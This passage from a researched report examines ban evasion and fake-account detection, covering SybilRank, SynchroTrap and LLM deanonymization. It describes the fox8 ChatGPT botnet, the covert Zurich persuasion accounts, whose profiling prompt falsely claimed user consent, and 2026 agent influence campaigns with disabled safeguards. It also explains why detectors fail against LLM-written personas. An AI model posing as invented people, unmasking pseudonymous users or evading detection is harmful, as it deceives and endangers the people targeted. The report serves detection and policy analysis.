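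Temporary accounts do not seem to have overwhelmed moderators. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Follow-up investigation of temporary accounts deployment on large wikis*, Wikimedia staff compared the 30 days before deployment with 30 days soon afterwards on four large sites, including the English and Spanish Wikipedias. They report no significant change in registrations, edits or total blocks, although a smaller share of the blocks applied to IP addresses. The comparison could not count unnoticed evaders, who are the most likely to benefit if fewer editors can see IP addresses.

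### Reddit's filter

Reddit's volunteer moderators can ban people only from the communities they moderate, and they have long struggled to recognise those who return. Niverthi and colleagues cite a Reddit figure from 2020 that moderators identified only 10% of evaders. Reddit presumably meant 10% of the evaders its own systems had found, since it could not count those nobody had detected.

Reddit has since given moderators an optional ban-evasion filter, which holds posts and comments from suspected evaders until a moderator reviews them. A mistake therefore delays an innocent person's post but doesn't remove their account. The filter cannot help someone receiving abuse in private messages.

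Reddit's recent figures mostly concern spam. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* reports that Reddit now uses language models to look for suspicious activity from the moment an account opens, and makes accounts that appear automated prove that a human runs them. Reddit also changed its rules in 2026 to ban creating accounts by automated or "agentic" means. It says its systems catch about 25,000 posts and comments a day, and that its AI tools cut users' exposure to spam by 20% in early 2026. None of these figures measures how often the filter recognises a banned person or holds up someone else by mistake.

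### When a language model writes the messages

Rewording messages with a language model removes a user's favourite phrases and habitual spelling mistakes, but it has much less effect on whom the account contacts. Someone who wants to harass the councillor has to write to her, or to people around her, whichever account they use. This is like returning to the same Wikipedia pages, which was the clearest sign of a returning user in Niverthi and colleagues' data. Writing to the same person is weaker evidence in a pile-on, when hundreds of unconnected people may be contacting her at once.

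A message's topic can also reveal its sender, however well the model has disguised the style. If a message brings up a planning dispute that only a few residents know about, the councillor may guess who sent it. Timing is more ambiguous. A new account that contacts her an hour after a ban looks suspicious, but software can post at any time of day, and many unconnected people join a large platform every hour.

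Device and network data do not depend on the text, so they should become more important as writing style becomes less useful for identifying returning users. Wikipedia's investigators already know the weaknesses of this data, which are that people share connections and old records expire. Only the platform has access to it, so volunteer moderators and targets will find it harder to prove for themselves that two accounts belong to the same person.

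Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that language models imitate writers imperfectly. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that they still struggle to imitate the implicit style of everyday authors. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) tested methods that judge whether two texts have the same author, and found that prompting a model to impersonate someone did not evade these methods.

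A returning harasser only needs to stop sounding like themselves, which is easier than sounding like someone else, so a language model that fails at impersonation can still help them avoid recognition. Better verification methods will help only to the extent that the user's writing habits remain in the text. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, use the probabilities that a language model assigns to words to measure how readily the style of one text transfers to another. Their method clearly outperformed prompting a model of similar size to make the comparison.

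Recognising which model wrote the messages would be a poor substitute for recognising the user, because many people use the same model. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026) found that identifying the model can also fail when the text has been deliberately rewritten.

### Matching people by what they reveal

Language models can also link accounts by facts people let slip about themselves. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), a paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested how well this works. Deanonymization means finding out who is behind a pseudonym, or which pseudonyms belong to the same person.

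Their system has four stages:

1. A model reads a user's posts and extracts identifying details, such as a city, a profession or an unusual hobby.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, arranged so that similar summaries have similar numbers, and finds the closest candidates.
3. A model compares the candidates on this shortlist and chooses the likeliest match. In some of the tests, a more capable model then checks that choice.
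4. The system estimates how confident it is in the match, and gives no answer if its confidence is too low.

The researchers needed cases in which they already knew the correct match. For one test, they took people who had linked to their LinkedIn profile from Hacker News, a technology forum, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts. For two others, they split individual Reddit users' histories in two and tried to match the halves. They split one set between film communities and the other into an earlier and a later period, separated by a year.

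The results are reported as precision, the share of the system's answers that are correct, and recall, the share of all possible matches that it finds. Requiring higher precision makes the system answer less often, so recall falls.

| Test | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | about 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% |
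| Reddit user across film communities | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| Reddit user before and after a year's gap | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% |

An older method, which compares structured data such as film ratings, had a recall of 0.2% or less at 99% precision in all three tests. The film test was hard because the system could use only people's opinions of films, and nearly half the users had mentioned just one film in both halves. Among users who had mentioned ten or more films in both halves, recall at 90% precision rose to 48.1%.

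Lermen and colleagues also gave an AI agent with web search 338 Hacker News profiles, again with the direct identifiers removed. The agent named 226 of the people correctly and 25 incorrectly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. In a smaller test, it identified 9 of 33 scientists from genuinely redacted interviews about their use of AI, though the researchers had to judge for themselves whether those matches were right.

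They acknowledge that people who link their accounts publicly have less to hide than most pseudonymous users, and that two halves of one account are naturally alike. Recall in practice is therefore likely to be lower.

### Who gains from the matching

The test with a year's gap is the closest to ban evasion, and Lermen and colleagues compare it to linking an abandoned account with a new one. But every user in it had written at least 100 comments before the gap and at least 100 after it. The median successor on Wikipedia made six edits, and most accounts in the Twitch raids sent a single message. Text this short rarely reveals the writer's city or profession, and if a language model is writing as an invented character, any such details will also be invented.

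A platform also has to search among many newcomers who have never been banned. Lermen and colleagues show how this affects precision. Let π be the share of accounts that really have a match, *t* the share of those that the system matches correctly, *f* the share of those that it matches to the wrong account, and *e* the share of accounts without a match for which it names one anyway. Precision is then

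π*t* / (π*t* + π*f* + (1 − π)*e*)

Suppose that one new account in 100 belongs to a banned user. The system links half of these accounts to the right banned user and 2% to the wrong one, and it also matches 2% of genuine newcomers to a banned user. Precision is then only 20%, and the other 80% of the accounts it flags belong to newcomers or are linked to the wrong banned user. To reach 90% precision with the other figures unchanged, the system could match no more than about one newcomer in 2,800. A platform can improve precision by checking only reported accounts, since a much larger share of those will belong to returning harassers.

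The same method works far better against a harasser's target than against a returning harasser. Someone who has posted under a pseudonym for ten years has written much more than a throwaway account will, and usually truthfully. If an agent can identify the person behind a pseudonym for a few dollars, many more people are at risk than the few whom the Twitch attackers researched by hand. The harasser can also tolerate errors that a platform can't, because a wrong answer has little consequence for the harasser, even if a stranger then receives the abuse.

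The main privacy objection is that a platform searching for returning users could expose the people who most need pseudonyms, including activists, whistleblowers and survivors of abuse. Lermen and colleagues list stalking and harassment among the likely harms of unmasking pseudonymous users. Someone who abandoned an account to escape a stalker has good reason not to want it linked to her new one, but the software may be unable to distinguish her from a ban evader.

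A platform can link two accounts without learning anyone's legal name, which protects some privacy, but if one account carries a real name, the link reveals who runs the other. Wikipedia's restrictions on investigators offer better protection. Investigators need specific evidence of misconduct before they can look at private data, few people have access, and they do not normally publish what they find. These limits would protect most users from routine matching, but a harasser has to misbehave again before anyone may check.

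Lermen and colleagues defend publishing their results by arguing that public models already have the capability, and that people cannot protect themselves from a risk they don't know about. They withheld their code, their datasets and the agent's exact prompts. Their co-author Joshua Swanson told wjamesau that "platforms where posts are publicly searchable are more exposed".

The paper suggests that platforms should limit bulk access to users' posts and detect automated copying, and that model providers should watch for attempts to unmask people. According to the paper, providers probably can't prevent unmasking, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. Limits on access may work better, but they would be hard to reconcile with how Wikipedia works, because its volunteers catch returning users by reading everyone's edits.

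## SybilRank at Tuenti: finding fake accounts from their connections

Matching a new account to a banned one requires enough writing or activity to compare, and a throwaway account has little of either. In the 2000s, researchers began to use an account's friendships as evidence instead. An operator can open a thousand accounts and make them all friends with one another, but a friendship with a real person needs that person's agreement. Researchers call a link between a fake account and a real one an attack edge. If attack edges are scarce, even a large group of fakes is nearly cut off from the rest of the network. In Douceur's terms this is still a test of resources, but the resource is other people's acceptance, which is harder to obtain than a phone number.

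SybilRank is the best-documented system of this kind. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues tested it at Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain, and described it in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (2012). Like the Renren and Facebook systems described below, it dates from a period when people or simple scripts ran fake accounts.

### How SybilRank works

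1. Staff check a small number of accounts by hand. The genuine ones become trust seeds, and the system divides a fixed amount of trust equally among them.
2. In each round, every account passes all its trust to its friends in equal shares, and receives whatever they pass to it. The total stays the same.
3. The system stops after about log *n* rounds, where *n* is the number of accounts. For Tuenti's 11 million accounts, that is about 23 rounds if the logarithm is to base 2.
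4. The system divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result. Staff then inspect accounts from the bottom of the list upwards.

Stopping early is essential. Trust can reach the fakes only through attack edges, so little of it gets there at first. Given enough rounds, it would spread until every account held an amount proportional to its number of friends, and the last step, which divides each account's trust by that number, would give every account the same score. This division stops popular accounts from ranking high merely because they are popular. It also means an operator gains nothing by giving a fake hundreds of fake friends.

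Suppose that four real accounts, A, B, C and D, are all friends with one another, and so are three fakes, X, Y and Z. The only attack edge joins D to X. A is the only seed and starts with one unit of trust. In the first round, A gives a third of a unit each to B, C and D. In the second, D divides its third equally among its four friends, so X receives 1/12. Dividing that by X's number of friends, three, gives X a score of 1/36, or about 0.028. No trust has reached Y or Z.

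| Account | Score with one attack edge | Score with three attack edges |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.102 | 0.083 |
| B and C | 0.065 | 0.042 |
| D | 0.056 | 0.042 |
| X | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Y and Z | 0 | 0.028 |

In the last column, Y has also befriended B, and Z has befriended C. The fakes still rank last, but the scores of Y and Z have risen from zero to two thirds of those of B, C and D. Genuine users' scores vary too, and on a real network that variation could easily hide a gap of this size.

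A genuine user three links from A would score 0 after two rounds, lower than X's score. To avoid penalising people for being far from the seeds, Cao and colleagues first use software to find communities within the network, then place seeds in each large one.

### What the guarantee covers

Cao and colleagues prove a limit on how many fakes can outrank real accounts. They assume that the attacker's links to real people, called attack edges, fall at random, and that trust spreads evenly among the real accounts within about log *n* rounds. With *g* attack edges, at most a constant times *g* log *n* fakes outrank real accounts.

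The limit does not depend on the number of fakes. An operator who buys ten thousand more accounts for a few cents each gains nothing unless more real users accept their friend requests. This makes the limit a strong defence against someone who needs thousands of accounts, but a weak one against someone who needs only five, because it allows roughly log *n* fakes for every attack edge. At Tuenti's size that is about 23, multiplied by an unspecified constant, so one real user who carelessly accepts a friend request could be enough for all five to escape detection.

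In a simulation, the researchers attached 5,000 fakes to a sample of 10,000 Facebook accounts. With 1,500 attack edges, fewer than one for every three fakes, a randomly chosen real account outranked a randomly chosen fake only 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### The results at Tuenti

Tuenti's users reported about 12,000 abusive accounts a day to a review team of 14 people. About 5% of the reported accounts were fake.

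The researchers ran SybilRank on a copy of Tuenti's whole friendship network from August 2011, which had 1.4 billion links. Inspectors checked the 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts and found that all of them were fake. They also checked 100 random accounts from each band of 50,000 in the ranking. Nearly all of the lowest 50,000 accounts were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. The researchers estimated that staff could review those 200,000 accounts in about 570 hours, while finding the roughly 180,000 fakes among them through user reports would take about 10,300 hours.

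Further up the list, the share of accounts that were fake dropped to about 50% and then 10%, because fakes with many real friends rank among real people. Tuenti kept its total number of fakes confidential, so the share of them that SybilRank missed is unknown.

SybilRank was much better than user reports at finding fakes (90% against 5%), but the other 95% of reports were not necessarily mistaken, because a real person can also send abuse and deserve to be reported. Most of the fakes that SybilRank found were spammers. Before running it, the team set aside very new accounts, since genuine newcomers have few friends. That would have excluded many returning harassers, because the median successor account on Wikipedia lasted only three and a half days.

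Boshmaf (2016) later tested another system at Tuenti, Íntegro, which uses predictions of which real users are likely to fall for fake accounts. Its precision was up to ten times SybilRank's. Since precision cannot exceed 100%, SybilRank's must have been about 10% or less in at least part of that comparison.

### The fakes on Renren had real friends

*Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) had already cast doubt on the idea that fake accounts have few links to real users. It examined 667,723 fake accounts that Renren, then the largest social network in China, had banned. About 80% had no link to any other fake. The rest formed 7,094 clusters, each with more links to real users than among its own members. The largest cluster contained 63,541 fakes, with 134,941 links to one another and 9.8 million to real users, or about 155 per fake.

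Even the links between fakes on Renren were mostly accidental. Software sold for managing fake accounts sent friend requests to popular users. Successful fakes became popular, so other fakes sent them requests, and fakes accepted nearly every request they received.

People accepted 26% of the fakes' friend requests, compared with 79% of those from ordinary users. But software can keep sending requests, so a fake can collect many friends even if three in four people refuse. With 155 attack edges per fake, *g* log *n* is far larger than the number of fakes, so SybilRank's guarantee no longer excludes any possible outcome.

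Cao and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how people joined. Tuenti was open only by invitation, so every fake began with a link to whoever had invited it, and fakes there did link densely to one another. The Renren sample may also exaggerate the problem, because it contains only accounts that had been caught, mostly by methods that look for spam, and spammers have to approach many strangers. Still, most large platforms let anyone join, as Renren did, so the Renren results are probably the better guide to them.

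Yang and colleagues built a detector to flag accounts that sent many friend requests, had fewer than half of them accepted, and had friends who were rarely connected to one another. In a test on 1,000 fake and 1,000 real accounts, it caught 98.7% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the real accounts. Renren used it to ban about 100,000 accounts between August 2010 and February 2011.

Facebook later developed a similar method for new accounts. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, which uses whom a new account tries to befriend and how those people respond to detect fakes. It achieved an AUC above 0.9 for users who had sent only a few friend requests. It could detect a harasser's new account only if that account sent friend requests.

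### SynchroTrap: accounts that act in step

Qiang Cao, the lead author of the SybilRank paper, later built SynchroTrap with engineers at Facebook. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes the system. SynchroTrap looks for accounts that repeatedly do the same things at about the same time, and doesn't use friendships. Operators often leave this pattern because they run many accounts from a few machines and have to meet customers' deadlines.

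The system records each action as a user, a time and an object, such as the page the user liked or the IP address they logged in from. Two actions match if they involve the same object and happen within, say, an hour of each other. The similarity between two accounts is the number of matching actions divided by the number of distinct actions they took between them. If each account likes ten pages in a week and eight of the likes match, their similarity is 8/(10 + 10 − 8), or about 0.67. The system links every pair of accounts whose similarity is above a chosen threshold, and accounts joined by a chain of links form a cluster.

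In August 2013, SynchroTrap found more than two million malicious accounts on Facebook and Instagram, in 1,156 campaigns. Facebook's security staff inspected a sample and confirmed that at least 99% of the sampled accounts in each category were malicious. Where the researchers could compare results with Facebook's other systems, those systems had not found at least 70% of the accounts.

Many of these accounts had belonged to real people. Among the reviewed accounts that promoted rogue apps, only 29% were fakes, and attackers had taken over most of the others through malware or deception. A hijacked account keeps its owner's friends. When the researchers ran SybilRank on Facebook's friendship network, some of the accounts that SynchroTrap had caught ranked in the middle or near the top.

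To avoid penalising innocent people, Facebook discarded clusters of fewer than 200 accounts. Above that size, almost every account in a cluster was malicious. Most harassment involves too few accounts to meet that threshold, and the largest recorded Twitch raid, with 222 accounts, would barely have passed it. SynchroTrap also compared accounts in daily and weekly batches, which is far too slow to stop a raid.

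### Deep Entity Classification: the company an account keeps

A later Facebook system also used the network around each account. An operator can choose an account's stated age and what it posts, but has much less control over everyone connected to it. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes an account by the properties of its friends, groups, devices and IP addresses, and of whatever those are linked to in turn. The system calculates more than 20,000 features for each account, including the average age of its friends and the number of accounts that have used the same device.

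SybilRank deliberately ignores an account's own properties. An early spam model relied mostly on whether a user had posted a link, and it classified almost everyone who had as abusive.

Human reviewers could not label enough accounts to train a model with so many features, so the researchers trained it in two stages. They first trained a neural network on more than 30 million accounts with rough labels, which came from user reports, simple rules and known attacks. The network reduced the 20,000 features to 32 numbers. The researchers then trained a second model on those numbers, using about 240,000 accounts that people had labelled.

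Facebook measured the results by prevalence, the estimated share of active accounts that are abusive, including those it has not caught. Over a month, prevalence averaged 3.8%, 27% lower than the estimated 5.2% without the system. Precision never fell below 97%. In a separate test on accounts that Facebook's earlier checks had let through, the system found half of the abusive ones at 95% precision. A model based on the accounts' own behaviour could not reach that precision.

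Xu and colleagues saw no sign that attackers adapted during the month they measured, although attackers had sometimes adapted to earlier detectors within hours. The abuse in the training data consisted of fake accounts, hijacked accounts, spam and scams. The researchers excluded rule-breaking by real people using their own accounts, which is the source of much harassment by a single person.

### Tests on accounts run by language models

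Some recent detectors perform well on old attacks. In *Adaptive Causal Coordination Detection for Social Media*, Ding and Han (2026) report an F1 score of 87.3% (the score combines precision and recall). Their data include Twitter accounts of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian operation that employed people to write its posts in the 2010s. *MoltGraph* (2026) provides a newer dataset of interactions on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The dataset is meant for comparing detectors, but the paper does not yet compare any.

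Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, ran a more direct test. They added campaigns written by a language model to real posts from up to 195 Telegram channels covering the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 invented channels, which published posts promoting a fictional claim and ordinary posts as cover. The researchers had created the campaigns, so they knew which channels a detector should find.

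Three of the five detectors looked for identical text, shared links or nearly simultaneous posts. Each found campaigns with its target trait but was close to useless on the others. The fourth looked for similar wording and was less accurate when campaigns were small or made vague claims. The fifth compared the meaning of posts, even between English and Russian, and did much better.

| Campaign | AUC of the meaning detector | Share of its top suspects that belonged to the campaign |
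|---|---|---|
| Four campaign posts a day per channel | 1.00 | 87% or more |
| One a day, with a vague claim reworded by each channel | 0.94 | 10% |
| One a day, with a vague claim in each channel's own voice | 0.87 | 3% |

The bottom two rows show that a high AUC can be of little practical use. The detector ranked the campaign's channels above most real ones, but it ranked the real channels that most resembled one another highest. Someone who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel.

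A looser setting would catch more of the campaign but also flag more real channels. When set to find 80% of the channels in the last row, the detector also flagged 16.6% of the real ones. It flagged 27% of the real channels aligned with Iran, 2% of Palestinian and other Arab channels, and none of the Israeli ones. Some of these groups are very small, but a plausible reason for the difference is that channels relaying the same news agencies resemble one another whether or not anyone coordinates them.

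When Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated the test in a simulation where a language model also wrote the ordinary posts, all five detectors failed. Ordinary channels in the simulation were about 40 times more alike than real ones by the detector's measure. The simulation exaggerates the effect, because a single model wrote every channel's posts and all the channels reacted to the same news. But ordinary channels on real platforms may also become more alike as more people use models to write their posts.

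Detectors that rely on links between accounts have also become less effective. Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *Beyond Individual Mimicry* that networks of accounts run by language models are usually detectable because their links don't resemble those in a human network. When the researchers built a network whose links did, both text-based and graph-based detectors performed substantially worse.

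### Why harassment is a hard case

A harasser has to reach only one person, whereas a spammer or propagandist has to reach many and so leaves a trail of friend requests, likes or posts. On many platforms, anyone can reply to a stranger or send them a direct message, so the account that abuses the councillor may have no friends. SybilRank could not score such an account, because it divides an account's trust by its number of friends, and both would be zero. At Tuenti, the researchers analysed only the main connected network, which left out about 75,000 accounts.

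Scammers on X already target people through replies. For *TBTrackerX*, Akhtar, Masood and colleagues (2026) set up an account that posted requests for help containing words such as "metamask", the name of a cryptocurrency wallet. In March 2024 it received 4,452 replies from 2,647 automated accounts, or 1.7 per account. Some offered genuine freelance work, but most of the campaigns studied were malicious. By the end of December, X had suspended 57% to 67% of the malicious accounts, depending on the campaign. The best detector the researchers tried had an F1 score of 0.88.

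Those accounts were probably easier to find than a harasser's would be. A scammer has to direct victims somewhere, such as to an email address, and accounts run by the same scammer often give similar directions. But a harasser who sends threats doesn't need a reply, so the harasser's accounts may have nothing in common except their target.

Harassment also needs few accounts. The detector in *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) links accounts that share hashtags, web addresses, images or similar text. It first discards any item that fewer than five accounts have used, and then any account with fewer than five of the remaining items of that kind. This removes many coincidental matches, but it would also remove four sockpuppets that were harassing the councillor. The meaning detector in *TeleTwin* found loud campaigns of only five channels. It mostly missed the quiet campaigns, even though they contained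 14 posts per channel over two weeks, more than twice the six edits of the median successor account on Wikipedia.

Lower thresholds would detect small groups, but they would also flag people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a newspaper reports how the councillor voted, and 400 residents each send her one message within the hour. If SynchroTrap compared these messages with her as the object, every pair of residents would have one matching action out of one, a similarity of 1. Four hundred sockpuppets doing the same would get the same score. To tell the two groups apart, the platform would need other evidence, such as the devices they used.

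Connections may be more useful for deciding which messages to deliver than which accounts to ban. Cao and colleagues suggested that a platform could use SybilRank's ranking to choose which users must solve a CAPTCHA. A platform could similarly hold a message to the councillor if its sender has no link to anyone in her wider network. This could stop even the first message from a single new account. It would also delay messages from constituents who have just joined, but not those from a hijacked account with a few local friends.

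## Persona networks written by language models

A persona farm is an operation that creates and runs many fictitious people, each with a profile, a history and a voice. Their posts used to be expensive to produce because a person had to write them. Within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, an operator on Twitter had begun using a language model to write them instead. By 2026, according to US officials, software was also opening the accounts and coordinating what they posted.

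### fox8: a network that posted its own refusals

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appears to have used ChatGPT. When a request broke OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT typically declined with a message containing the words "as an AI language model". Some bots posted whatever ChatGPT returned, including these refusals.

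The researchers searched tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 for that phrase and found it in 12,226 of them, from 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 of the accounts by hand. About three quarters probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers, and the rest looked like bots. Some of the bots repeatedly linked to the same three websites, which posed as news outlets and urged visitors to install suspicious software. The researchers then collected every account that had linked to any of the three sites and named the network fox8 after one of them.

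The accounts posted selfies stolen from other people, followed one another and mostly promoted cryptocurrency. They had 74 followers on average. Most were more than seven years old, but the three websites were registered only in February 2023, so the operator had probably bought or taken over old accounts. Accounts that old would have met the minimum account age that some Twitch channels require.

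The accounts' recent tweets included 1,205 that revealed a language model was writing them. In 81% of these, ChatGPT was declining to write something harmful or hateful. Harmless requests rarely produce a refusal, so this share doesn't show that the operator mostly asked for abuse. The model's safeguards kept some abuse from being written and left a phrase in public that anyone could search for. But operators can easily avoid leaving such phrases. As Yang and Menczer pointed out, they can filter them out or use a model that has no safeguards.

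### What the detectors found

The researchers tested three tools on the network. Botometer, which scores Twitter accounts on more than 1,000 features, rated nearly all the fox8 accounts as human. Its developers had trained it before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero, which estimates the probability that a model wrote a text, gave scores near zero, even for the refusals.

OpenAI's text detector did better when the researchers ran it on each tweet separately and averaged the scores for each account. They compared fox8 with 1,140 human accounts whose tweets predated ChatGPT and chose the cut-off that best separated the two groups, which gave an F1 score of 0.84.

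They then tried the same cut-off on 1,986 accounts from a random sample of Twitter in May 2023, and the detector labelled 815 of them, or 41%, as bots. They inspected the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many had posted just one or two very short tweets, and even "thank you" and "amen" scored above the cut-off. If 1% of the sample, about 20 accounts, really did use a language model, then more than 97% of the flagged accounts did not, even if the detector caught every one that did. Abusive messages are often short too, so a platform could hardly ban anyone on this evidence.

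Text written by language models may be easier to detect over a longer period. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million posts from Chirper.ai, a social network on which every user is a language model with an assigned character and a memory. Over the year to May 2024, the agents' posts became easier to tell from human ones. The agents also drifted away from their assigned characters and grew more like the accounts they were connected to. With no human intervening after setup, 31% of the agents posted something toxic at least once.

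These agents talked only to one another, which may be why they drifted. A persona that answers real people and has an operator who can correct it might stay in character longer. Newer models may also hold a character better than those of 2023 and 2024.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit community of almost 4 million users. Members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The poster awards a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind.

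The researchers, who have stayed anonymous, described their system in a draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025):

1. A language model discarded posts that called for recent knowledge.
2. Software assigned each remaining post at random to one of three kinds of reply: a generic one, one personalised to the author, or one in the style of past winning comments.
3. For personalised replies, a model read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
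4. Models wrote 16 candidate replies.
5. Another model compared the candidates in a knockout tournament.
6. A semi-automated account posted the winner.

A researcher read every reply before it went up, to check that it was not harmful.

Published counts of the comments differ. The draft covers 1,061 posts, but the researchers wrote it before the experiment ended. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives a total of 1,783 comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the archive that the moderators later released, which contains 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. The researchers had disclosed 34 accounts, according to the University of Melbourne's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded*.

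The account claimed an identity or personal experience in 42.9% of the archived comments, and in 46.1% it referred to the identity of the person it was answering or of another group. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes accounts that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and a worker at a domestic violence shelter.

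None of the draft's six steps kept an account's story consistent across discussions. The archive contains about 20 comments per account that make a personal claim, so a suspicious reader who opened an account's history might have found claims that could not all be true. According to the draft, no user ever suggested that a model might have written the comments.

The draft reports that 18% of personalised replies, 17% of generic replies and 9% of replies in the community's style earned a delta, compared with about 3% of human replies. These rates exclude posts that were later deleted by their authors, which made up more than half of the sample. According to The Decoder's totals, the accounts earned 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or 7.7%, which is still well above the human rate. A delta shows that someone found an argument persuasive that day, but is little evidence of whether they still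 agreed a month later.

### Exposure and the argument over ethics

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had finished. The moderators filed an ethics complaint and waited for the university's answer before informing the community on 26 April. Their announcement, which the AI Incident Database reproduces as *META: Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), listed 13 accounts that were still active. Reddit had already removed the other 21 for breaking its rules.

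Nobody has explained what led Reddit to those 21 accounts, or when it removed them. If it removed them during the experiment, it caught more than three fifths of the accounts without ending the campaign. Reddit learned that the accounts were connected only when their operators disclosed it. It then banned the rest. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the company was considering legal action.

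The researchers apologised for breaking the community's rule against undisclosed AI, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so and that asking for consent would have made the study impossible. The university's ethics commission had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not legally binding. The commission later formally warned the lead researcher, though it judged the risks minimal and the findings too valuable to suppress.

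The moderators replied that the team had manipulated people who had not agreed to take part, and had switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the commission again. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that members would no longer trust that they were talking to people. The researchers eventually decided not to publish.

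According to 404 Media, the instructions given to the model for the profiling step falsely stated that the users had consented to the analysis. A model provider has no simple way to check such a statement.

### From persuasion to harassment

The Zurich accounts tried to persuade people and almost never commented more than once in the same thread. The archive's 1,532 comments are spread over 1,515 threads, so no one faced a pile-on or repeated messages. The comments also had to be civil enough to pass a researcher's check. The experiment is relevant to harassment mainly because it shows that invented people can take part in a closely moderated community for months without its members noticing.

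The profiling may matter more for abuse than it did for persuasion. The success rate was 18% with personal details and 17% without them, a difference well within the margin of error. But a harasser can use such details to frighten the councillor, and the Zurich model guessed them from no more than 100 posts and comments.

A later experiment found a limit on covert persuasion that would hardly affect a harasser. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot for everyday tasks. For some, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income when the subject came up naturally. Over eight weeks this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open argument with a chatbot moved them by 0.36. Much of the difference came from lack of opportunity, since the chatbot never raised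 the subject with 40% of the people assigned to covert persuasion.

Every author on r/changemyview had asked for counterarguments, which created an opportunity to reply. A harasser can write to a target at any time, and the message can do harm even if the target isn't interested in it or persuaded by it.

### The agent networks of 2026

On 18 September 2026 the New York Times published *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, by Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026). It describes campaigns by Iran, China and groups in Israel that ran on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and operate without the developer's oversight. The operators used these models to build agents, which are programs that can use other software and complete tasks on their own. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with posts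 and coordinated the messages. In most cases the operators had turned off the safeguards that would normally make the models refuse.

The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in large cities and tagged journalists and politicians in comments containing memes and attacks on Republicans. The accounts had nearly 80,000 followers, according to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), which reprints most of the report. Tagging people in a comment notifies them, so the same method could deliver abuse to a journalist who follows none of the accounts.

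The officials attributed the Iranian and Chinese campaigns to those countries' governments, and two Israeli campaigns to private companies. One of the companies, IntelEye, was founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. Its accounts commented on Israel's coming election, both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

IntelEye denies trying to influence anyone. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said the company was researching how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*. He said it bought 10,000 accounts and gave them to agents running on the Chinese model DeepSeek, but only about 1,000 worked and their comments did little to increase engagement. *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026) reports that he also conceded IntelEye should have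 told the platforms. Meta said it had removed most of the accounts.

Most of what is known about these campaigns comes from unnamed officials and researchers, who called them crude. Meta's threat report in August called attackers' experiments with AI a "technically significant development" and mentioned Iranian and Israeli campaigns without giving details. No one outside these organisations can inspect the accounts as Yang and Menczer inspected fox8.

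X has released even less. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reports that in August X announced it had found a "bot farm" of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Only 200 of them had posted about American data centres, the subject of the announcement. X did not say what the rest were doing, how many people any of the accounts had reached, or what connected them to China. It said it had suspended the accounts that broke its rules. A month earlier, X had posted live updates for 24 hours on its campaign against chatbot spam (Montti, 2026, *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*), but updates on what it caught cannot show how much it missed.

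### How a persona farm divides the work

The first job is **getting accounts**. IntelEye's figures suggest that this is still an obstacle, since nine in ten of the accounts it bought were useless. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that ready-made accounts cost 1 to 12 euro cents on most platforms. With IntelEye's failure rate, a working account would cost between €0.10 and €1.20 at those prices. The price IntelEye actually paid is not public.

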